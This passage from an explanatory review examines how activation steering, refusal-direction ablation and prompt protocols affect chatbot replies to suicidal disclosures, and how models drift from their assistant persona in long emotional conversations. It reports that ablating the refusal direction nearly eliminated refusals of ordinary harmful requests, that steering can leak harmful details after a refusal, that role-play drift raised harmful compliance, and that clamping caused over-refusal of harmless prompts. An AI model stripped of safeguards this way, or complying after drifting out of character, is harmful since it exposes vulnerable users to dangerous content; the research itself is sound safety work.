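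| X-Sensitive, Llama | 39.1% → 0.0% | 55.4% → 39.1% | 21.7% → 21.7% |

In every case, suppressing refusal reduced both refusals and the share of replies that named the risk of suicide or self-harm. The share of risky replies rose in every case except Llama on X-Sensitive, where there were only 92 posts.

According to the appendix, the researchers did not run significance tests on these shares of risky replies. They instead tested the average number of flags per reply, without correcting for multiple comparisons, and found significant increases in the same five cases. Chance is still a poor explanation for the Reddit results, since Phi's increase of 27 percentage points over 646 posts is about ten times its standard error. When the researchers ablated a random direction instead, the share of risky replies stayed close to the baseline, at 47.8% in Phi and 46.4% in Llama.

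Risky replies may have increased for different reasons in the two models. On the Reddit posts, Llama's refusals fell by 34 points and its risky replies rose by 24, so poor replies in place of refusals could account for the whole increase. Phi's refusals fell by only 17 points while its risky replies rose by 27, so suppressing refusal probably also worsened some replies to posts that Phi would have engaged with anyway.

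Interventions of this kind often have side effects. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) steered three open models towards one behaviour at a time and scored 67 behaviours. Each intervention significantly changed 22 to 33 other behaviours on average, and the most common pattern was a trade-off between elaborate and terse replies. They added directions rather than ablating them, so their figures don't apply directly to ablating refusal. But refusals are usually short, so suppressing them may lengthen replies and give a judge more to flag.

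Ablation also left many of Phi's softer refusals in place. On the Reddit posts, explicit refusals fell from 19.7% to 0.5%, but about 18% of replies still referred the person elsewhere or offered only generic sympathy. This fits *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026), which found that different kinds of refusal have distinct directions. Strengthening any of these directions made a model refuse more, in much the same way. But models with the safety-refusal direction ablated still declined 30% to 50% of requests that were incomplete or beyond their abilities.

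Ablation would be dangerous as a safeguard, whatever its effect on replies to disclosures, because it also reduced refusals of ordinary harmful requests from 95% to 12% in Phi and from 87% to 2% in Llama. Someone in crisis may disclose distress in one message and ask for dangerous information in the next, which an ablated model would be less likely to refuse.

### Putting refusal back under the protocol

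The clinician protocol also moved both models' activations away from refusal. Goel and colleagues tested whether this shift explains why the protocol helps. They measured the shift's average size, then imitated the shift without the protocol and cancelled it with the protocol. If the shift explained the benefit, imitating it should make replies safer, and cancelling it should make them risky again.

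For Phi on the Reddit posts, where the protocol condition also included labels, the results were:

| Condition | Refused | Risky |
|---|---|---|
| No protocol | 35.3% | 44.7% |
| No protocol, shift imitated | 15.2% | 57.4% |
| Protocol | 1.7% | 2.9% |
| Protocol, shift cancelled | 10.5% | 3.7% |

Imitating the shift produced 60% of the protocol's reduction in refusals but raised the share of risky replies. Cancelling the shift restored about a quarter of the lost refusals but only 2% of the risk the protocol had removed. The shift therefore explains part of the drop in Phi's refusals under the protocol, but almost none of the improvement in its scores. The protocol must also change what Phi writes when it doesn't refuse.

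Random shifts of the same size hardly changed Phi's refusals. But without the protocol, a random shift raised the average number of flags from 0.74 to 0.90, while the refusal shift raised it to 0.98. Much of the extra risk in the table's second row could therefore come from any shift of this size rather than from suppressing refusal in particular.

Phi showed the same pattern on the other two collections, though the separation was less complete. On SH-Detection, cancelling the shift raised refusals from 18.5% to 47.0% and risky replies from 4.8% to 9.6%. The average number of flags rose significantly, but the share of risky replies stayed far below the 35.3% recorded without the protocol.

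Llama did not show the pattern. Cancelling the shift brought back no refusals on any of the three collections. Imitating it reduced explicit refusals on the Reddit posts from 18.6% to 6.2%, but a random shift also reduced them, to 7.7%. Adding more of the refusal direction brought refusals back, to 23% at the highest strength, while an equally strong random push brought back none. The direction can make Llama refuse, but the protocol seems to reduce its refusals mainly in some other way.

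The same random shift also lowered Llama's share of risky replies from 48.2% to 37.4%, so a difference of about 11 points is weak evidence about the effect of any particular direction. The increases after ablation on the Reddit posts were more than twice as large.

The researchers had also used Phi's refusals of suicidal disclosures to help choose where in the network to intervene, which risked making the results circular. They therefore repeated the Reddit tests at a point chosen using only ordinary instructions. Ablation still raised the share of risky replies, to 68.0%, and cancelling the protocol's shift still restored some refusals without restoring the risk. But ablation no longer significantly reduced how often Phi named the risk. The evidence that suppressing refusal reduces acknowledgement of danger is therefore weaker than the evidence that it raises the risk score.

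### What the risk score measures

GPT-5-nano produced all of these scores. Goel and colleagues refer to clinician validation and say their clinician co-authors reviewed the findings, but they give no figures for how often clinicians agreed with GPT-5-nano's scores for replies to suicidal disclosures.

The figures that do exist come from *RubRIX* (Goel, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which developed the rubric for replies to people caring for relatives with dementia. Three of its authors jointly accepted the judge's assessment of 133 out of 150 replies (88.67%), and two clinician authors accepted 94.67% of the assessments they reviewed. These reviewers decided whether an existing assessment was reasonable, which is easier than reaching the same one independently. *RubRIX* also warns that the rubric may not work in other domains without substantial adaptation. The researchers rewrote the rubric's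 items for suicidal disclosures but kept the same five dimensions.

Bentley and colleagues showed that language models can come close to clinicians when judging replies to people at risk of suicide. But they used larger judges, a different rubric and whole conversations, so their result can't validate GPT-5-nano as the judge here.

Random mistakes by the judge wouldn't explain the main contrast. If it wrongly flagged each of the 29 items 1% of the time, about a quarter of all replies would have at least one false flag. But under the protocol, only 2% to 5% of replies to the Reddit posts had any flag.

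The overlap between the protocol and the rubric is a bigger problem. The rubric's first item is whether a reply misses signs of suicide risk, and the crisis version of the protocol has the model start by stating its concern. Other items cover failure to defer to professionals, poor advice about coping and overconfident claims. The protocol requires a referral, and in a crisis it rules out most advice and keeps the reply short, which leaves little to flag. The prompt also supplies the crisis numbers, and the judge would probably accept them as accurate, even though they may be useless to someone outside the United States.

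A very low score also doesn't guarantee a very good reply. In the dementia study, Goel, Lee and colleagues had models revise their replies using the judge's feedback, which reduced GPT-4o mini's score by 97%. Clinicians who compared 50 pairs of original and revised replies from six models saw consistent but modest improvements in empathy and in how well the replies acknowledged distress. Similarly, the protocol could improve replies less than the fall from about half of replies to a few per cent suggests.

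The score also doesn't measure severity. *Inform, Coach, Relate, Listen* (2026), another paper from the group, cautions that RubRIX counts problems without weighting them by clinical risk. A reply that overlooks a suicide plan and one that makes a sweeping generalisation both count as risky.

The rubric may be especially lenient towards refusals. When the researchers cancelled the protocol's shift in Phi on SH-Detection, 47.0% of replies were refusals but only 9.6% of all replies were flagged, so at least 79% of the refusals were not. Nearly all the replies in that condition named the risk, so a reply could apparently acknowledge the danger and decline to continue without being flagged. Judd and colleagues saw a model withdraw similarly as people disclosed more.

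The ablation results are good evidence that removing refusal doesn't produce the kind of reply the rubric favours, but they don't show that people were better off when the model refused them. If many refusals aren't flagged as risky, replacing them with longer, imperfect replies will increase the share of replies flagged as risky, even if some users would prefer the imperfect reply.

People's own accounts don't settle the matter either. In *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) asked 32 users and 21 mental health professionals to rate the psychological effects of chatbot refusals on a seven-point scale. The professionals averaged 4.07 and the users 3.64, both close to the middle, and the difference could easily be chance. The scenarios came from news reports and Reddit discussions, where bad experiences are more likely to appear. Participants expected the long-term effects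 to be better than the immediate ones, which may mean that some saw a refusal as unpleasant but useful if it led to other help.

Single posts can't show how the model responds after the user replies. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) points out that people can be expected to turn down at least the first referral to crisis care, and that current laws and testing frameworks don't specify what a chatbot should do next. Since January 2026, California has required companion chatbots to refer suicidal users to crisis services. Under the crisis protocol, the model also makes this referral, then asks whether the person is safe and can reach someone. Goel and colleagues did not test what the model writes if the person answers no.

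### Less refusal is not the same as better care

If the main result holds, a developer can't judge replies to people in crisis by how rarely a chatbot refuses, because ablation in Llama removed nearly every refusal but also led to replies that named the danger less often and, on two of the three collections, contained more problems.

Ablation would also do little to improve most of the models in the study, because six of the eight refused fewer than 4% of the Reddit posts at baseline. The researchers tested ablation on the two that refused most, both of which are small open models. Gemini 3.8 Flash refused 0.4% of these posts but gave risky replies to 17.8%, so almost all of its problems were in replies that engaged with the post.

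In an exploratory analysis, the researchers traced which features influenced the wording of 20 inattentive replies from three even smaller models. Features related to distress or danger were often present, but other features influenced the wording more, such as those for hedging in Gemma-2-2B and forum-style sympathy in Llama-3.2-1B. This is at least consistent with a model that represents the danger but still writes in a stock way. But they traced only bad replies, so they couldn't determine whether the features behind good replies differ. They also traced one of the models through a substitute.

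The written protocol currently has better evidence than ablation. It is also easier to use, because anyone who can write a chatbot's instructions can add it, while ablation requires access to the model's internals. But the comparison is uneven, because the protocol specifies what a good reply should contain, while ablation only removes one kind of bad reply. A fairer comparison would use an internal intervention that pushes the model towards something useful, such as asking whether the person is safe.

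## Whether steering can turn recognised danger into a safer reply

*pSAE-chiatry* reports that amplifying a suicide feature in Gemma-2-2B, rather than removing one, had a causal effect on the model's behaviour. Its abstract calls this a proof of concept and doesn't claim that the replies became safer. Amplification would also have a causal effect if it merely made the model talk more about suicide or refuse to answer.

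A convincing test would steer a model's replies to real crisis disclosures, have clinicians rate them alongside unsteered replies, and repeat the comparison using a random steering direction of the same size. The larger experiments since then have tested the related tasks of recognising medical hazards and answering harmful requests.

### Correcting missed hazards

The first section described a probe from *Interpretability without actionability* that separated hazardous from harmless medical cases with an AUROC of 98.2%, although the model's own answers caught only 45.1% of the hazards. The study then tried to close this gap by steering.

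Two models assessed 400 short patient cases, each presented as a message shared by a care coordinator. They had to say whether the message contained a hazard and what to do about it. Physicians judged 144 of the cases hazardous, for reasons including drug interactions, obstetric emergencies and suicide risk. Qwen 2.5 7B missed 79 of these cases.

The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on Qwen's middle layer and clamped the 20 features most associated with hazards to their average strength in cases where Qwen had caught the hazard. Separately, they subtracted the average activation for missed hazards from the average for caught ones, and added multiples of the difference to the activations at layer 23. The other model, Steerling-8B, routes computation through 33,732 named medical concepts, so the researchers could set the hazard concepts directly.

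| Intervention | Misses corrected | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 20 hazard features clamped | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Qwen, 20 random features clamped | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Qwen, caught-minus-missed direction, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen, random direction, strength 1 | 7 of 79 | 7 of 65 |
| Qwen, caught-minus-missed direction, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |
| Steerling, hazard concepts switched off | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
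| Steerling, random concepts switched off | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |

The best intervention raised the share of hazards Qwen caught from 45% to 56%. The researchers ran out of computing time before they could test a random direction at strength 10. At strength 5, a random direction corrected three misses and lost nine correct detections, while the chosen direction had a net gain of ten, so the choice of direction probably matters. But the researchers computed the direction from the same 144 cases they tested it on, so the gain would probably be smaller on new cases.

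The steered runs also have no reported false-alarm counts. Unsteered Qwen already flagged 40 of the 256 harmless cases. A direction that just made Qwen recommend a doctor more often would correct some misses but add false alarms.

### Problems with the triage test

The paper suggests that steering a model while it runs may have fundamental limits. That is a broad conclusion to draw from this experiment, especially from the autoencoder result.

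The researchers trained the autoencoder on 62,662 tokens, fewer than four for each of its 16,384 features. Widely used autoencoders are trained on hundreds of millions of tokens or more. In this one, an average of 1,455 features were active per token, so it had not learned to describe an activation with just a few. Setting 20 features to ordinary strengths may therefore have been too small a change to matter. Steering with random features also had no effect, which would also happen if a software error stopped the intervention from being applied. The paper's explanation, that later layers compensated for the change, is also possible.

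Clamping can change what a model writes. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) greatly increased refusals in Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, by clamping a single feature. The feature came from an autoencoder that keeps only 32 features active per token.

The scoring in the triage study also missed some safe answers. The researchers searched each answer for phrases such as "call your doctor", but because the prompt mentioned a care coordinator, models often advised contacting the patient's provider instead. A refined search raised Qwen's share of hazards caught to 72.9%, which reduced its misses from 79 to 39. About half of the errors that steering had to fix were therefore probably acceptable answers that the first search missed.

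The paper argues that this flaw affects steered and unsteered answers equally. That may be true of the counts, but the flaw also makes the corrections harder to interpret. The original search also decided which cases went into the "caught" average, so the steering direction may partly separate answers addressed to the patient from answers addressed to the coordinator. Some of the 19 corrections could be only changes in wording.

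The cases also came from two sources. One physician wrote 200 of them, of which 132 were hazardous, and the other 200 were real patient messages, of which only 12 were hazardous. A detector that could only tell the two sources apart would reach an AUROC of about 0.83. Qwen's answers caught 47% of the hazards in the physician's cases and three of the 12 in the real messages, but the study gives the probe's result only for both sources combined.

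The number of ranking errors still limits how much the source could explain. AUROC compares every hazardous case with every harmless one, which makes 36,864 pairs here, and the best probe ranked about 680 of them wrongly. The physician wrote both cases in 8,976 of the pairs. Even if every error were among these, the AUROC for the physician's cases would be about 0.92, so the probe must detect more than the source. But only 2,256 pairs consist of two real messages, which are the cases most like what people send to a chatbot. If every error were among those pairs, the AUROC for real messages would be about 0.70.

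The probe already reached 0.96 at the first layer tested, before the model had done much processing. Vocabulary may therefore explain much of the probe's success, as it did for the toy detector that flagged a student's essay. If so, saying that the model "knows but doesn't act" overstates what the probe found.

The study is also nearly silent on suicide. Only two of the 144 hazards were suicide-risk cases, and Steerling caught both without steering.

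In Qwen's activations, the direction that separated hazardous from harmless cases was about 60 degrees from the direction that separated caught from missed hazards (a cosine of 0.50). Recognising a hazard and acting on it therefore seem to be at least partly separate in the model, so a direction that detects hazards well wouldn't necessarily work well for steering.

Steering may help more with assessment than with the reply. *Navigating through the hidden embedding space* (2025) reports that steering helped small models fill in a standard depression questionnaire from people's social media posts. A more accurate score could help decide who needs attention, but a person or model would still have to write the reply.

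### Steering in proportion to the risk

The strongest results for steering come from work on harmful requests. *How to Tame a Multi-Headed Hydra?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents CAM-Steer, which leaves the activation unchanged when a prompt looks safe and changes it more as the estimated risk rises. It covers seven categories of harm, including self-harm.

To prepare CAM-Steer, the researchers record a model's activations at the last token of 200 safe prompts and 200 harmful prompts from each category, then average the activations within each group. CAM-Steer then handles each new prompt in three steps.

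It begins by estimating the risk in each category. It scales the prompt's activation $h$ to length 1, giving $z$, and measures how much closer $z$ lies to the harmful average $p_k$ for category $k$ than to the safe average $s$, with both averages also scaled to length 1:

$$m_k = z \cdot p_k - z \cdot s, \qquad w_k = \min\!\left(1,\ \max\!\left(0,\ \frac{m_k - a_k}{b_k - a_k}\right)\right)$$

The risk score $w_k$ is 0 up to $a_k$, a level that 95% of safe prompts stay below, and reaches 1 at $b_k$, the median for harmful prompts in the category.

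Each category has a direction that points from the harmful average to the safe one. CAM-Steer next combines these into a single direction, $v$. It removes the part of each that lies along $z$, adds what remains in proportion to the categories' risk scores, and scales the sum to length 1.

Finally, it sets the strength. Each category has a maximum angle $\phi_k$, which the researchers chose on separate prompts, and CAM-Steer rotates the activation towards $v$ by

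$$\theta = \max_k(w_k)\,\frac{\sum_k w_k \phi_k}{\sum_k w_k}, \qquad h' = \lVert h \rVert\,(\cos\theta\; z + \sin\theta\; v)$$

Suppose a prompt to Llama-3.1-8B scores 0.8 for self-harm, 0.4 for violence and zero for everything else. The maximum angles in this model are 37.5 degrees for self-harm and 22.5 for violence. Their average, weighted by the risk scores, is 32.5 degrees, and multiplying it by the highest score gives a rotation of 26 degrees. The new activation keeps about 90% of its original component and gains a safety component equal to 44% of its length, which stays the same. CAM-Steer applies this rotation once, at the last token of the prompt, and the model then writes its reply as usual.

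The researchers compared CAM-Steer with nine earlier steering methods on 200 self-harm prompts. These are the shares that GPT-4.1-mini judged safely handled, with three of the earlier methods for comparison:

| Method | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 92.5% | 86.5% | 99.5% |
| CAM-Steer | 95.5% | 97.0% | 99.0% |
| AdaSteer | 96.0% | 85.0% | 100% |
| CAST | 96.0% | 82.5% | 100% |
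| K-Steering | 94.0% | 70.0% | 99.5% |

Steering raised the number of prompts Llama handled safely from 173 to 194. Chance is unlikely to explain the increase, which is almost four times its standard error, and directions built from two other samples gave safe-handling rates of 96.0% and 95.5%. The other two models had little room to improve. Five of the nine earlier methods lowered Llama's score, so developers can't assume that a steering method designed for safety will make answers about self-harm safer.

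In one failure, K-Steering made Llama respond to a self-harm prompt by repeating fragments of a web address. The reply contained no harmful advice, but it would not help someone in crisis.

### What "defence success" leaves out

Wang and colleagues measure the defence success rate, which is the share of replies that contain no harmful assistance. "I can't help with that" counts as a success, and so does a thoughtful reply that asks whether the person is safe. The judge also scored helpfulness from 1 to 5, but that score doesn't affect the rate.

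A high defence rate doesn't necessarily mean good care. Without steering, Llama-3.1-8B passed on 86.5% of self-harm prompts, while Goel and colleagues' judge found problems in 55.5% of its replies to suicidal posts on Reddit. The two studies used different messages and judges, so the figures aren't directly comparable. But the defence rate isn't lowered by a missing question, a generic referral or an abrupt end to the conversation.

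In the earlier example, a user has found a home for their cat and wants help with a text to their sister. A model that writes a good text and asks the user nothing would probably be judged safe, since the judge's instructions count a normal answer to a harmless prompt as safe. CAM-Steer might not intervene, because it computes its harmful averages from requests that the dataset's annotators had already labelled as harmful.

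The steering direction points towards the average safe prompt, so steering makes a self-harm prompt's activation look more like an ordinary prompt's at that layer. This works well for blocking harmful answers, though the experiment doesn't establish why. In a crisis safeguard, a monitor that read the activation after steering could underestimate the danger, so developers would need to take the reading before steering.

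### Steering towards something more useful

A reply to a person in crisis needs to help them as well as avoid harmful advice. *ALTSTEER* (Kwon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) steers models to refuse a harmful request and then offer an explanation or a safer alternative.

Their method uses two directions. For the refusal direction, they subtract the average activation on harmful prompts that the model answered from the average on harmful prompts that it refused. For the alternative direction, they give the model the same harmful prompts twice, once with instructions to refuse briefly and then give a reason and a safe alternative, and once with instructions only to refuse briefly. They take the difference between the average activations and remove the part that lies along the refusal direction.

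The method intervenes only if the prompt's activation already leans towards refusal, averaged over all layers. It then changes the balance as the reply proceeds. For Llama-3.1-8B, the strengths at token $i$ are

$$\lambda_{\text{refuse}} = 1.5\left(1 - \sqrt{\tfrac{i}{512}}\right), \qquad \lambda_{\text{alternative}} = 1 + \sqrt{\tfrac{i}{512}}$$

Refusal starts at a strength of 1.5 and the alternative at 1. By token 128, refusal has fallen to 0.75 and the alternative has risen to 1.5.

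Across four sets of harmful prompts, ALTSTEER raised the share of Llama's replies that offered a safe alternative from 22.4% to 61.1%. The refusal rate barely changed, so ALTSTEER mostly added alternatives to replies that would otherwise have been bare refusals. The share did not rise for Qwen2.5-7B (84.3% before and 83.1% after), because it usually offered alternatives already.

The steering that improved Llama's replies also made those offering an alternative more likely to leak harmful information. The share of them that did so rose from 8.6% to 18.0%. Because many more replies now offered an alternative, these unsafe replies rose from about 2% of all replies to about 13%. Most of them also refused the request, so a model can decline at the start and still reveal something dangerous a few sentences later. Steering towards alternatives without the refusal direction led to a higher leakage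 rate, 24.9%.

GPT-4o made these judgements. They seem fairly reliable, since it agreed with the majority of three human annotators on leakage in 98% of 200 replies. The leakage rate would be very worrying in answers to people at risk of suicide, but Kwon and colleagues don't report self-harm separately.

An "alternative" is also a low standard for crisis care. The judge accepts either a support resource or an explanation of why the request is harmful, which a suicidal person could easily hear as a lecture. The safeguard's trigger also depends on the model leaning towards refusal. Six of the eight models that Goel and colleagues tested refused fewer than 4% of suicidal posts on Reddit, so a safeguard with this trigger might seldom act when someone discloses suicidal thoughts.

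Still, Kwon and colleagues' method for building the alternative direction could be useful. A researcher could collect a model's activations on the same disclosures, both when it follows the clinician protocol and when it responds without it, and use the difference to steer the model towards asking about safety. The steered model would then have to do better than one that simply keeps the protocol in its instructions. Kwon and colleagues' main comparison doesn't include the equivalent test, in which Llama keeps the instruction to explain and suggest an alternative. They acknowledge that having a model rewrite its refusals may produce better replies when there is time for a second pass.

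### Side effects on everything else

O'Brien and colleagues tested always-on steering by clamping their refusal feature in Phi-3 Mini at two strengths. They compared the results with those from a system prompt that told the model to consider safety before answering. The refusal rates below come from WildGuard, a set of harmful and harmless prompts, many of them deliberately misleading. MMLU tests general knowledge and GSM8K tests school mathematics.

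| Phi-3 Mini | Refused harmful | Refused harmless | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 58.3% | 6.0% | 68.8% | 82.5% |
| Safety system prompt | 69.5% | 18.1% | 68.0% | 83.5% |
| Feature clamped at 10 | 90.7% | 40.6% | 58.6% | 70.0% |
| Feature clamped at 12 | 96.0% | 68.4% | 36.0% | 35.6% |

At the higher setting, the model refused two thirds of the harmless prompts, and its accuracy in mathematics fell by more than half. It never refused a question on the ability tests, so extra refusals don't explain the lower scores. O'Brien and colleagues suspect the features behind refusal are entangled with general abilities.

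The system prompt blocked fewer single harmful prompts but barely reduced the model's ability. It did slightly better than the stronger clamp in longer conversations designed to extract harmful content, where attempts succeeded 29.4% of the time with the system prompt, 32.6% with the stronger clamp and 55.9% with the unchanged model.

A model that refuses 68% of misleading but harmless prompts would probably turn away many people who disclose that they are in crisis. As a conversation continues, a loss of general ability could also make the model worse at following what the person has said.

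Conditional steering is meant to avoid this damage, and activation capping has a similar aim. CAM-Steer intervened on none of the ordinary test prompts in Qwen, 3.8% in Llama and 16.2% in Gemma, without lowering scores in reasoning or coding. But conditional steering can still do damage if it triggers on the wrong prompts. In Kwon and colleagues' tests, CAST triggered on many mathematics questions, and Llama's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 74.6% to 0.4%. With ALTSTEER, it was 74.3%. These comparisons depend on how well researchers set up competing methods. CAST answered 87.6% of the harmless prompts in a test of over-refusal when Kwon and colleagues ran it on Llama, and 97.5% of a similar set when Wang and colleagues did.

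Wang and colleagues also found that steering can weaken a model's existing safeguards, and their results suggest that fitting the steering to each prompt reduces this effect.

A trigger that works well on a benchmark would still act mostly on people not in danger. CAM-Steer's calibration lets about 5% of safe prompts score above zero in a category, the same false-alarm rate as the earlier detector, for which only about 3% of alarms would be right. Most of the unnecessary changes would be small, because the angle grows with the risk score. But the steered reply has to be good for a student writing about suicide prevention as well as for a person in crisis, because the student is the more common case.

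### Why a feature's label may not predict its effect

A developer choosing a feature to strengthen might pick one from a catalogue labelled "suicide prevention" or "concern for the user". These labels are usually written by a language model shown the passages where the feature is most active. They describe when the feature activates, but steering depends on how the feature affects the model's reply.

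In a sparse autoencoder, the encoder determines when a feature turns on, but clamping the feature adds its decoder direction, which is a separate set of numbers. The effect on the reply depends on how later layers use that direction, which is the unknown $k$ in the toy model. Clamping a feature that responds to messages about suicide prevention could lead the model to ask about the user's safety, add a helpline number or write in the style of a public health leaflet.

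Clamping can also hold a feature at a strength it rarely or never reaches in ordinary text. O'Brien and colleagues found that Phi-3 Mini's replies usually began to change only above a strength of 10. The passages used to label a feature give little evidence of how a model behaves when that feature stays so strong at every token.

A feature can be active during a refusal without causing it. O'Brien and colleagues looked at features that were active while Phi-3 Mini refused a harmful request, clamped the candidates one at a time, and found that only some increased refusals. The researchers also cite earlier work in which descriptions matched the contexts that activated features but could fail to predict the effects of steering. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) avoided choosing features by their written descriptions because automatic labelling was too limited.

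Steerling's concepts have names from the start, but these were no more useful for predicting the effect of steering. When its hazard concepts were simply set to one fixed level, switching them off worked best, although their names suggest turning them up. Switching off random concepts corrected even more misses, so the hazard concepts were probably not controlling the answer.

A feature's label sometimes does predict what steering with it will do. In Claude, steering with the emotion directions that Sofroniew and colleagues studied changed the model's preferences much as their correlations predicted. But the only way to find out whether a label predicts the effect is to strengthen the feature and read the replies. To test a crisis feature, researchers would try several strengths on open disclosures, indirect ones like the text to the sister, essays about suicide, and ordinary requests. Clinicians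 would then rate the replies without knowing which ones came from the steered model.

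## Keeping a model steady in long emotional conversations

Most of the steering experiments tested only a model's reply to a single message. A person in crisis may write to a chatbot for hours, or return every night for months, and a model that responds well to the first disclosure may respond badly to a later one. In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards can be less reliable in long exchanges, where "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". The company said ChatGPT might correctly point to a hotline when someone first mentions suicidal intent, but many messages later give an answer that the safeguards are meant to prevent.

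OpenAI's later models seem to stay more reliable in long conversations. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (Morrin, 2026) describes a 40-turn test on suicide and self-harm that OpenAI published in October. The August version of GPT-5 gave fewer desirable replies as conversations grew longer, while the October version was more stable. *ChatGPT*, a heise online news report on the update, puts the new models' expected reliability in longer conversations at 95%.

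Results on harder tests are less reassuring. In May 2026, OpenAI reported that further updates to ChatGPT had improved safe responses by 50% in long conversations about suicide and self-harm, on tests designed to be challenging. The company doesn't give the starting rate, but it can have been at most two thirds, because a 50% increase from anything higher would exceed 100%.

### Harm without an unsafe reply

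Morrin argues that risk often builds gradually, without any single reply that a safety test would flag. A user may sleep less, see fewer people and think about little besides the chatbot, while every reply they receive is kind. "I'm here whenever you need me" is harmless once, but may not be at four in the morning to someone who has stopped answering their friends. Many of the newer tests run for five turns, whereas harmful spirals can last for hundreds of exchanges over days or weeks. Morrin cites a 16-year-old in California who died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversation with ChatGPT, including more than 3,000 messages about their mental health and suicidal thoughts.

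The article is a viewpoint that draws on press reports and early clinical accounts, so it can't establish how common such trajectories are. *Fusion-fission forecasts when AI will shift to undesirable behavior* (2026) analyzes real chat logs containing 207,443 chatbot replies to 19 people who reported psychological harm. Undesirable replies tended to follow one another. The correlation between one reply and the next was 0.09, compared with −0.07 when the researchers shuffled the order. Chance can't explain that difference, but it is small. If one reply in ten were undesirable, the difference would correspond to roughly a 24% chance of an undesirable reply straight after another, and 8% after an acceptable one. About three quarters of undesirable replies would come straight after an acceptable one, so a monitor triggered by the first bad reply would give little warning of most of them.

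Morrin also warns that nobody can reliably read a person's mental state from a transcript, and that the patients at highest risk are sometimes the ones who say the least. The same limit applies to a model's activations, which depend on what the user has typed. Morrin therefore wants researchers to measure what happens to people after a conversation, including their urge to continue and their sleep that night.

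### Finding the Assistant's character

One possible cause of the weakening is that the model slips out of its character as a helpful AI assistant. Before developers train a language model to play this character, it has learned to continue the speech of many others. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for the assistant character in the activations of three open models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

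They drew up a list of 275 roles, from editor and consultant to ghost and oracle. Each model played every role under five different instructions and answered 240 questions under each, which gave 1,200 replies per role. A grading model picked out the replies that took on the role, and the researchers averaged the activations over all the tokens in them. They did the same for replies in which the model answered as itself. The Assistant Axis is the difference:

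$$a = \bar{h}_{\text{default}} - \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\bar{h}_r, \qquad v = \frac{a}{\lVert a \rVert}$$

Here $\bar{h}_r$ is the average activation for role $r$, $R$ is the number of average activations from replies that fully took on a role, and $v$ is the same direction scaled to length 1. A higher score $h \cdot v$ means the model is closer to its usual character.

This direction is the difference of means from the first section, so it also captures any other difference between the two sets of replies, such as plainer prose. But a second method gave a similar direction. The researchers computed the direction along which the roles varied most, without using the model's default replies. Reviewers and consultants were at one end, ghosts and bards were at the other, and the default Assistant was very close to the first end. The cosine between the two directions was above 0.71 at the middle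 layer of each model.

Steering the models along the axis also changes their behaviour. Models steered away from the Assistant became more willing to claim a human name and life history. Steering towards the Assistant made them less likely to comply when a prompt told them to play a harmful character.

### When models leave that character

Lu and colleagues then simulated 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects: coding, writing, the user's emotional problems, and the nature of AI. Three language models took turns playing the user. In coding conversations, the tested models' scores stayed within the Assistant's range. In therapy-like conversations and discussions about AI, they fell much lower. This persona drift appeared in all three tested models and with all three simulated users, although Llama drifted more when discussing AI than when discussing emotional problems.

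The researchers also found that some of the lowest scores followed vulnerable emotional disclosures, demands that the model reflect on its own nature, and requests to write in a particular voice. Technical questions, practical how-to questions and editing requests kept scores high.

The model seems to react mostly to what the user has just written, although "drift" suggests a slow slide. The content of the latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the next reply's score, but only 10% of the variation in how far the score moved from the previous reply. In one conversation, Qwen began by playing a criminal, and a series of practical questions brought it back to its usual range.

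A conversation can still escalate, because the user's next message depends partly on the model's last reply. If the model promises to be the only companion someone needs, they may disclose something more intimate, which pushes the model further from its usual character.

Unlike real users, the simulated users were instructed to evoke "interesting persona behavior". Those instructions applied to all four subjects, so they can't fully explain the difference between coding and therapy. But a simulated user probably has more chances to follow them in an emotional conversation, so the difference could be smaller with real users.

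In another experiment, the researchers gave Qwen a role in the first turn and asked a harmful question in the second. The further the first reply was from the Assistant end, the more often the second reply was harmful, with a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52. Replies close to the Assistant end were rarely harmful. But a low score isn't harmful in itself, since the angel and demon roles were about equally far from the Assistant end and the demon gave more harmful answers.

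A high score on the axis doesn't guarantee a safe reply to someone in crisis either. The user who wants help with a text to their sister is asking for editing, and requests like that keep a model in character. The model can miss the danger while behaving as it usually does, so the score would probably stay high.

### How activation capping works

Activation capping keeps the score from falling below a minimum, $\tau$:

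$$h' = h - v \cdot \min(h \cdot v - \tau,\ 0)$$

If the score is at least $\tau$, the second term is zero and nothing changes. Otherwise, the rule adds just enough of $v$ to raise the score to $\tau$. The rule therefore sets a lower limit on the score. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026), which adapts the method to stop models from gaming their tasks, uses "cap" only for an upper limit.

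In a toy model with two-number activations, $v$ is (0.8, 0.6) and $\tau$ is 4. The activation (5, 3) scores 5.8, so capping leaves it unchanged. The activation (1, 2) scores 2, so capping adds 2 units of $v$ and gives (2.6, 3.2), which scores 4. Steering that always added 2 units would also have moved the first activation, to (6.6, 4.2). Both methods leave the component perpendicular to $v$ unchanged at that layer, so a danger signal perpendicular to $v$ would still be readable there.

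Capping one layer did little, so Lu and colleagues capped eight of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80, all in the second half of the network. The best value for $\tau$ was the 25th percentile of scores in the role-playing data, also roughly the Assistant's average score. If the Assistant's scores spread evenly around that average, about half of its ordinary replies would fall below $\tau$ and be changed, usually only slightly, though Anthropic, where several of the researchers worked, describes capping as intervening only when activations drift beyond a normal range.

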